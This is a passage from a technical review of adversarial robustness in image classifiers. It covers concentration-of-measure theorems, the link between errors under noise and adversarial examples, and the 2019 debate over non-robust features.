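Here n is the dimension, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The group found that the formula is close to the optimum even without a constant factor. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1 per cent, it gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in 10 million, it gives 0.23, so the ReLU network, at 0.18, was somewhat worse than the best possible.

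The reason is a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. If one point on the sphere is called the north pole, another point's height above the equator is its coordinate along the axis through the pole, which is nearly always close to zero. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole.

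For a given error rate, a classifier's errors are farthest from a random point on average when they form a round cap centred on a pole. This follows from a classical result called an isoperimetric inequality. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface reaches 11.5 degrees from the pole, and a random point is on average about 79 degrees from its edge. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface is near the pole that the cap has to reach 84 degrees to cover 1 per cent. Its edge is then 6 degrees, or a distance of 0.10 on a sphere of radius 1, from the equator, where nearly all the points are.

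Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. By contrast, for the data spread slightly around a line, a hundredfold cut in ordinary errors was enough to remove nearly all the adversarial examples.

The group compared the formula with 60 trained networks of three designs, including an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the errors were about as far away as the formula allows. So these networks had no weakness to attack beyond making some errors, and on this data the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce the error rate. The group also concluded that adversarial examples here have no distinguishing feature that could be used to detect them, because most ordinary errors are also close to a correctly labelled point.

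The spheres give fairly clear evidence that better fitting helps. With enough data, the quadratic network had no adversarial examples left. But almost all the benefit comes from removing errors far too rare for a test set to contain. The ReLU network had fitted a very simple distribution about as well as sampling could verify, and a search still found errors near typical points.

### Theorems for other distributions

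Other researchers soon extended the argument beyond spheres. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved the most general version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They assume only that the input distribution is concentrated, meaning that any set holding at least half of the probability is close to nearly all the rest. Any classifier with a fixed error rate, such as 1 per cent, then has an error close to almost every input. In the proof, enlarging the set of errors by a short distance makes it cover half of the probability, and enlarging it again makes it cover nearly everything.

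Their result covers spheres, normal distributions and any input made of n independent components. In the last case, an attacker needs to change only some multiple of √n components, which is a multiple of 100 when n is 10,000. But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the paper left open whether real images are concentrated in this sense.

Both of these results need the classifier to make some errors to begin with. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped that condition. They put all the classes on the same sphere and assumed that no class is anywhere more than V times as dense as an even spread would be. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. With probability at least

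1 − V√(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

the classifier either mislabels a random member of that class or gives a different label to some point within a distance ε of it. If two classes each fill one hemisphere evenly, V is 2, and for n = 500 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 90 per cent.

The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier. But when the classes meet at the equator, pushing a point across it also changes the correct label, so the moved point isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The theorem shows that classes spread this widely cannot be kept well apart. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that natural classes are not spread so widely.

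Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If a class is spread evenly over all possible images, an L2 change of length 1 is enough to cause misclassification for more than 99.9 per cent of its members, however many pixels they have. But an image drawn from such a class would look like static. The theorem is also much weaker for L-infinity budgets. It guarantees nothing at 8/255, a common choice for colour photographs, and the group found examples showing that it could not be improved much.

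Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function with Lipschitz constant L turns d independent normal random numbers into an image, which is closer to how image generators work. For any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the images, more than 80 per cent of images lie within a distance 2L of an image with another label. If d is 100, L is 1 and the images have a typical length of about 10, that distance is about a fifth of an image's length, and this fraction shrinks as d grows.

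Because its result applies to any classifier, including a person, the paper also concludes that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

They also proved that two classifiers which agree on nearly all the data must share many perturbations that change both answers. This is one possible explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models, and it doesn't require the models to be nearly linear.

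Using an image generator fitted to CIFAR-10, they calculated that for a quarter of the images, a perturbation of 10 per cent of the image's length must be enough to change any classifier's answer. For an adversarially trained network, 0.2 per cent was enough, which is fifty times smaller. The bound therefore leaves most of that network's fragility unexplained, although the group suspected that the bound was loose.

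### How evenly spread are real images?

All these theorems require the data to be spread out, but photographs are not spread out much. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so natural images are concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible images.

Shafahi and colleagues used a thought experiment to show that adding pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. They imagined replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a square block of b × b identical pixels, and proved that the L2 perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier then grows exactly b-fold. The length of the image itself also grows b-fold, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. Tanay and Griffin had found much the same when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier. Ordinarily trained networks did become more fragile on the larger digits, but Shafahi's group attributed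 this to the training, since adversarially trained networks scaled as the theorem predicts.

The kind of image matters more than the number of inputs. A digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels has 3,136 inputs and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, yet networks were far more vulnerable on the photographs. The group attributes this to photographs varying in more ways and so spreading over more of the space. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the budget and the norm. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) describes how the vulnerable share of the data grows with the budget, depending on the local geometry of the data and the boundary. Whether a robust classifier exists is a separate question.

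One can also measure how concentrated a real set of images is. Gilmer's group found a region that contains 1 per cent of MNIST digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. They also trained a convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7 per cent, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Given how the digits are distributed, the errors could have been about five times as far away.

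Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed this into a general method. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and gains as few images as possible when expanded by the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, expanding the region they found raised its share of the test images from 5.9 to 18.1 per cent. A classifier whose errors filled exactly that region would have a robust accuracy of about 82 per cent.

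They then matched the region to an adversarially trained network from 2018, whose ordinary error rate of 12.7 per cent rose to 53.0 per cent under attack. The region grew only from 14.2 to 29.2 per cent. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the results were much closer, at 10.7 per cent for the network and 8.3 per cent for the region.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) widened the gap on photographs with a better search. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, they looked for regions on one side of a flat boundary and raised the CIFAR-10 estimate from about 82 per cent to above 93. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples in these collections.

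That conclusion seems right about the geometry, but the estimates may overstate what a classifier could achieve. The search doesn't use labels, so it might select unusually bright images, for example, and no sensible classifier would get exactly those wrong and everything else right. For this reason, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that estimates of the limit have to take labels into account.

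Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its members in a set of exponentially small volume. This is because a robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region that carries its label, and in high dimensions trimming a thin layer off a region removes nearly all of its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 500-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves only about 10^−23 of its volume. Since people classify images fairly robustly, Pal and colleagues infer that natural images probably are concentrated in very small sets.

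Their second theorem also requires the classes to be separated, because two classes could crowd into the same place. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a fraction δ of its members, and at most a fraction γ of its members lie within 2ε of another class's set. Then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of the inputs under any L2 change of up to ε.

They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, and its density grows without limit towards that point. The other fills the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary around the small class separates the two robustly. Shafahi's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the unlimited density makes V infinite and the formula then gives no guarantee.

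We don't yet know whether photographs meet the condition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares Pal's result with the earlier theorems and treats neither as the settled description of real data. Zhao reads the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and doubts that it alone explains practical adversarial examples.

The two concentric spheres meet Pal's condition. They are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that compares a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 withstands every change shorter than 0.15, whether or not the changed point stays on a sphere. Gilmer's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it applies only to classifiers that make errors, and this one makes none. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but they give no general method for finding one. Even 50 million examples were not enough for the ReLU network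 to learn a rule this simple.

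## Noisy and corrupted images: adversarial examples as ordinary errors under distribution shift

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument about spheres to real images. It uses noisy copies of a single photograph, whose distribution is simple and known exactly, unlike the distribution of photographs in general.

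Classifiers make many mistakes under distribution shift, when their inputs differ from their training data. Blur, fog and random noise all lower accuracy, even when people can still easily recognise the picture. If there is a large region of misclassified images near each photograph, random noise will sometimes land in it, and an attacker only has to find its nearest point. In that case, whatever causes the errors in noise also explains adversarial examples.

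### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise of size σ adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and a correctly labelled photograph lies at a distance d from it. Only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the photograph across. That component is a weighted sum of the n random numbers, with weights whose squares add up to 1, so it is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The classifier makes an error when the component exceeds d, which happens with probability

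μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1 per cent, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, the noise has a typical length of σ√n = 0.1 × 388, or about 39. The nearest error is nearly 170 times closer to the original photograph than a typical noisy copy is. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of length 0.23 alters each pixel value by 0.0006, far less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can record.

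As on the sphere, the distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as the error rate falls. Ford and colleagues considered L2 changes of length 5, which leave an ImageNet photograph looking almost the same. To withstand such changes, a classifier with a flat boundary would need an error rate below 10^−15 in very heavy noise (σ = 0.6).

### How well the formula fits

The group tested five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained on noisy images. The other two were copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. For each test image, the group estimated the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps to increase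 the loss while staying within the budget.

Most images fell close to the line the formula gives for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated from this line most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

Inception v3 labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of one test picture, a panda, as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula therefore puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. The formula applies to each wrong label separately, though, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found an image classified as "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

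For undamaged photographs, the match is an observation about these networks, and a different network could in principle have a small error-free zone around each photograph. For the noisy copies, a theorem closely related to the result for spheres, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, limits how far away the errors can be. For any classifier that gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, where μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary achieves this maximum. All five networks were already close to this maximum, so their errors could be much farther from noisy images only if the networks made fewer of them.

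### Training against one kind of error and testing on the other

If the two kinds of error have a common cause, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images corrupted in various ways, each at five levels of severity. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the five levels.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
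|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images, and training on noise made the networks moderately harder to attack. But both kinds of training reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network was right 85.7 per cent of the time, the adversarially trained one 55.3 per cent and the noise-trained one 19.4 per cent. This is probably because fog and low contrast change an image smoothly over large areas, whereas noise mostly disturbs fine detail.

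On MNIST, robustness to adversarial changes did not bring robustness to noise. An adversarially trained network withstood small L-infinity changes, apparently by rounding each pixel to black or white. But its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy was 27.5 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for the ordinary network. The formula didn't apply because the adversarially trained network's decision boundary was far from flat.

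Noise is also a useful check on defences. The group tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they hid the gradient that attackers follow. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a test that takes little compute would have revealed the flaw.

A network can fail badly without an attacker. An Inception v3 network trained on noisy images correctly classified 57 per cent of very noisy ImageNet pictures, but only 10 per cent in the public version of the same test, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

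Results like these support the argument that robustness research should study many kinds of distribution shift. A network that relies on superficial patterns in its training data will fail whenever a shift disturbs them, and tiny perturbations are the worst case of only one narrow kind of shift. Networks trained against that kind alone may come to rely on other superficial patterns, as their trouble with fog and contrast suggests. Ford and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a defence also report accuracy on corrupted images. They pointed out that any model failing in ordinary noise is already insecure, because an attacker can use that noise.

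Fitting the noisy distribution well turned out to be hard. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise (σ = 0.15) reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent on noisy test images. Each training image received fresh noise every time the network saw it, so the network had plenty of noise samples but too few distinct images, which suggests that training on more images would help.

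### Networks that withstand large random noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, emphasised the opposite side of the comparison. They trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they measured the shortest perturbation along the gradient that fooled the network. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image they had successfully attacked.

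For a typical pair of classes, about 90 per cent of the test images had an adversarial example. Random perturbations fooled the network on only 0.2 per cent of those images at twice the length of the adversarial perturbation, 2.6 per cent at five times the length, and 41 per cent at ten times. On ImageNet, random perturbations ten times as long as the adversarial ones fooled two standard networks on only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of the attacked photographs.

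The group proved that this is what a flat boundary should produce. If the boundary is at a distance ε and the perturbation is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image, the chance of crossing is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

When δ is ten times ε, this probability is about one in 10 million for a CIFAR-10 image and less than 10^−300 for a photograph with 150,528 inputs. Sutton's group concluded that random sampling is a very inefficient way to find adversarial examples or to remove them through training.

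The apparent contradiction with Ford's group arises because the two groups hold different things fixed. Ford's group fixes the noise per pixel, so its total length grows with the number of pixels, while Sutton's group fixes the total length, so the noise per pixel shrinks. In the earlier example, with an error 0.23 away, noise ten times that long changes each pixel value by about 0.006 and practically never crosses the boundary. Noise of 0.1 per pixel has a length of 39 and crosses it 1 per cent of the time. A classifier can therefore look stable or unstable in noise depending on how much noise the tester adds.

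The small networks were more sensitive to noise than the flat-boundary calculation implies. At least one of 2,000 tries succeeded for 41 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, though with a chance of one in 10 million per try, this should almost never happen. Either the boundary curves towards the images, or the attack missed closer errors because it searched in only one direction.

The groups differ on training with noise. Sutton and colleagues found that even large amounts of noise hardly reduced the share of images with an adversarial example, and that accuracy fell. Part of the disagreement comes from how they counted an image as vulnerable, which was if any perturbation up to an L2 length of 5 worked. The average successful perturbation was much shorter, between about 0.4 and 1.5 depending on the classes, so training could have doubled the distance to the boundary without changing the count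 much.

Another result challenges the view that adversarial examples are ordinary errors. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much Gaussian noise an image can take before fewer than 70 per cent of its noisy copies keep its label. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial images lost their wrong labels at much lower noise levels than natural images lost their labels. Bell and colleagues argued from this, and from the angles at which paths between images cross the decision boundary, that high dimension can't be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

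The difference in noise tolerance is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image close to the boundary, where noise can easily push it back across. In one example from Ford's group, the network assigned the wrong label with 61 per cent probability to an adversarial image at a distance of 0.12 from the original. Moving the image another 0.07 in the same direction raised that probability to 99 per cent.

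### Corruptions and attacks in newer models

Classifiers have become much better at handling corrupted images since 2019, partly because their training data now contain such images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found the usual kinds of noise, blur and compression in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, so these corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for models trained on it. The paper therefore introduced six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Results varied widely among 58 models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

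Resistance to adversarial attack has improved less than resistance to corruption. In *REVAL* (2025), a test of models that take both images and text, all the models coped well with corrupted images but lost accuracy on adversarial images made for a different model. One model's accuracy fell by 41.1 per cent. Models with a different image-processing component from the attacked one lost 2 to 5 per cent, which was still more than they lost under corruption. The gap between corruption and attack is wider when the attacker has access to the model itself. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a classifier of medical images kept 92 per cent of its normal performance under common corruptions and 18 per cent under a PGD attack.

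The noise formula explains how such a gap can arise. Raising accuracy in noise of σ = 0.1 from 99 to 99.9999 per cent would cut errors by a factor of 10,000, but it would increase the distance to a flat boundary only from 0.23 to 0.48. Corruption tests use far too few images to measure error rates that low, so a model can score almost perfectly on them and still be easy to attack.

Other comparisons suggest that the two kinds of robustness also depend on different things:

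- *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes image classifiers with a progressively narrower internal layer. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2 to 50.2 per cent along with clean accuracy, while robust accuracy was low throughout. It had little room to fall, however, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.
- Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 ImageNet models. For a given network design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the shifted test sets, whereas pre-training on more data raised it.
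- Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 models with budgets of up to 1/255. Average scores on a group of tests that includes distorted and unfamiliar images accounted for at most 27 per cent of the variation in robust accuracy. Some of the individual tests even had a negative correlation with it.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) confirms that adversarial training can make a model worse under distribution shift, but finds exceptions when the training attacks are small.

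Some ways of resisting noise offer no protection against an attacker. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 trained models on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. The accuracy of one of the better models fell from 87.4 to 77.3 per cent, and that of a very small model fell from 78.4 to 30.5 per cent. Models that averaged over larger patches tended to lose less accuracy, and the paper proves that doubling the width of a suitable smoothing filter cuts the noise energy to about a quarter. Averaging cancels random changes, but it doesn't cancel an attacker's changes, because these can all go in the same direction within a patch.

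Gaussian noise still seems more closely connected to attacks than other corruptions are. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks with random noise added to their internal signals, modelled on the disturbance that a chosen kind of image change had caused in an ordinary network. Noise modelled on the effects of Gaussian image noise protected against attacks almost as well as noise modelled on the attacks themselves, while noise modelled on other natural image changes protected much less. Robustness to one of those other changes mostly did not carry over to the rest.

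## Training on mislabelled adversarial images: the evidence for non-robust features

A network's error rate on noisy copies of a photograph roughly determines how far the photograph is from the nearest adversarial example, but it doesn't explain why the network gets the noisy copies wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and looked for the cause in the data. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the photograph.

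### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if a similar condition holds after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget to every image:

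E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, give every pixel value a fixed plus or minus sign, and let f be the average of the signed values (leaving out the scaling). Suppose f is about 0.005 for cats and −0.005 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.002 within each class. The sign of f gives the right label 99.4 per cent of the time. But an attacker who may change each pixel value by 8/255 can shift f by 0.031, which turns a typical cat's 0.005 into −0.026. If the class averages were 0.2 and −0.2, the same attack would not change the sign of f for a typical image.

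Ordinary training lowers the loss by using whatever is useful, and nothing in the loss depends on whether a feature is robust.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so the group used trained networks to filter them. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image x's label. Because the starting image had nothing to do with that label, anything in it that the adversarially trained network did not respond to was useless for predicting the label.

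The group then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network as the filter. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original test images.

| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
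| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The new network was far more robust than an ordinary one, although only its training images had changed. So gradient descent doesn't produce fragile networks from every data set. But most of the original robustness was lost. At the smaller budget, the new network's robust accuracy was 77.3 per cent on its own training images, 62.5 per cent on rebuilt test images and about 48 per cent on the original test images. Overfitting and distribution shift therefore each caused part of the loss.

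Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. Training on the rebuilt images gave a robust accuracy of 18.9 per cent at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original result, but only about 12 per cent at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They concluded that changing the data alone doesn't make a network reliably robust. Their L2 result is still well above the zero that ordinary training on the original images gives.

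### Adversarial images with the attacker's label

The better-known experiment uses only small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then chose a wrong target class for each training image. They used projected gradient descent to alter the image, by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, so that the network would assign it to the target class. They then labelled each altered image with its target class and trained a new network from scratch on these images.

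The two training sets use different rules for choosing target labels. In the fixed-label set, the target is the next class in the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". In the random-label set, each image's target is a class drawn at random, which matches the true class about one time in ten.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each by about 0.009 on average, or two brightness levels in an 8-bit file. A person would still clearly see a cat in the image labelled "deer". To that person, every label in the fixed-label set would look wrong, and the labels in the random-label set would look random.

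The group tested the new networks on ordinary images with their correct labels. They also ran the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
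| Adversarial images, fixed labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The network trained on the fixed-label set got 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. It gave the shifted label to only 16.2 per cent. A person who learned the classes from the same set would give every image the shifted label, calling dogs frogs, for example, and would score zero. The network's accuracy was 44 per cent on a separately collected test set with the same classes, so its result wasn't just due to a peculiarity of the usual test images.

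Apart from the visible dog, only the perturbation systematically links a dog image to the label "frog". If the new network recognises real frogs, the perturbation must contain something that real frogs also have. A pattern that only exploited an accidental weakness of the first network would be absent from real frogs, so it couldn't help the new network recognise them.

Another control supports this reading. When the group used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations for the fixed-label set, the new network classified only 5.8 per cent of ordinary test images correctly and gave 65.5 per cent the shifted label. It had learned to associate the images' visible content with the wrong labels.

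The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns in one network would often reverse them in another. The group trained five network designs on the fixed-label set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

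### Why a better fit need not help

In the earlier example of data slightly spread around a line, the second coordinate was pure noise, so a better fit made the model rely on it less. Now suppose the second coordinate helps predict the label. For one label, x1 has mean 1 and x2 has mean 0.05, and for the other the means are −1 and −0.05. Both coordinates have independent normal noise, with standard deviation 0.5 for x1 and 0.02 for x2. The model is again f = x1 + k·x2.

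The most accurate choice is k = 31.25, which gives a clean accuracy of 99.93 per cent but a robust accuracy of about 24 per cent at an L2 budget of 0.1. Setting k = 0 lowers clean accuracy to 97.7 per cent but raises robust accuracy to 96.4 per cent. An engineer who chooses between these models by clean accuracy will therefore always pick the less robust one. More data only bring k closer to 31.25.

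Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general case of two normal distributions with the same covariance (how the data vary in each direction). The most accurate classifier gives a lot of weight to directions with little variation, such as x2, where even a small perturbation is relatively large. Adversarial training produces a classifier that treats these directions as noisier than they are and so relies on them less, which can reduce clean accuracy. But the group also constructed data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

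On this account, the network has learned real regularities of the input distribution, but they differ from the ones people use. It therefore labels typical inputs correctly but fails the stricter standard of labelling every input as a person would. For this reason, the group called adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" and argued that robust training has to build in human assumptions about which changes matter.

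### The replies of 2019

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test the paper's claims and published six comments with the authors' answers. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, both initially sceptical, independently reproduced the relabelling results.

Nakkiran (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. His attack raises the target network's probability for the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks confident in the correct one. A pattern that really belongs to the wrong class should also affect the ten networks, so the attack avoids such patterns. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent of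 the examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 per cent for an ordinary attack.

He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both attacks. The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy on ordinary test images, measured against the true labels and against the shifted labels.

| Attack used to make the training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
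| Ordinary, L-infinity | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, L2 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the network learned almost nothing that helped it recognise real images. His results for ordinary attacks also show that the original effect depends on the setting. Under the L-infinity attack, the visible content had more influence than the perturbation, though the accuracy of 23.7 per cent was well above chance.

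Nakkiran also built a data set in which, he argued, no feature is fragile. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier became fragile in much the same way when it fitted noise images.

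Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that correcting such faults won't be enough to remove the problem, since some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer predicts. That seems a fair answer, but it doesn't settle how many adversarial examples come from useful features and how many from such faults. An attacker needs only one weakness, and for nearly every image Nakkiran tried, he found one that isn't a useful feature.

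Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data. In the example of data on a line, x2 is zero at every data point, so x1 and x1 + 100·x2 are equal there and both are useful. The second is non-robust at a budget of 0.02, although nothing in the data justifies including x2. So every distribution has non-robust features under the formal definition.

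Goh pointed out that some features may be "contaminated", meaning that they combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition of non-robust features includes these, but argued that such features couldn't explain the result of the fixed-label experiment. An attack on a contaminated feature would reverse only the useless part. A new network trained on the attacked images would then link the useful part to the wrong label and do badly on real images, which didn't happen.

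### Do visible features leak into the labels?

One weakness of the random-label set is that robust features can still correlate slightly with the labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Before the attack, random labels make the feature useless, because half of the images labelled "cat" are dogs. But each attack also moves the feature 0.1 towards the new label. A network could learn this weak correlation and then do very well on real images, where the feature correlates much more strongly with the label.

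Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He trained a linear model on only ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could calculate directly. Trained on the random-label set, the model classified 23.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. He compared this with a total of 88 per cent, but the accuracy originally reported for CIFAR-10 was 63.3 per cent, so leakage may explain a larger share than he stated. The 23.5 per cent is also a lower bound, because a more complex set of robust features might leak more.

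Goh's model reached 6.81 per cent accuracy on the fixed-label set, which is worse than guessing. The visible content in that set consistently points to the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't reverse this. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-label result. That result, 43.7 per cent, is therefore the stronger evidence, although it is the lower figure.

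Another comment, by Eric Wallace, questioned whether the perturbations were special. He showed that a network can learn to classify real images from another model's mistakes, or from its outputs on an unrelated set of images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is the same process as learning from mislabelled adversarial images. If a model labels a horse on a green background "frog", a new network trained on that label can learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. Labels that look wrong can pass on anything useful the first model has learned, whether or not people can see it.

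### What the theory adds

A linear classifier shows how this works. Suppose it has N training images x_i in two equally large classes with labels y_i = ±1, and its weights are w = Σ y_i x_i, which is what a single gradient step from zero gives, up to scale. An attack towards the label t_i adds ε t_i u to the image, where u is w scaled to length 1. A second classifier, trained in the same way on the altered images with their new labels, has the weights

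w′ = Σ t_i (x_i + ε t_i u) = Σ t_i x_i + Nεu

because t_i² = 1. If the new labels are random, the first sum mostly cancels. For 50,000 images of length 28, its typical length is about 6,300, while at ε = 0.5 the second term has length 25,000. The new weights therefore point mostly along the old ones, and the second classifier largely reproduces the first.

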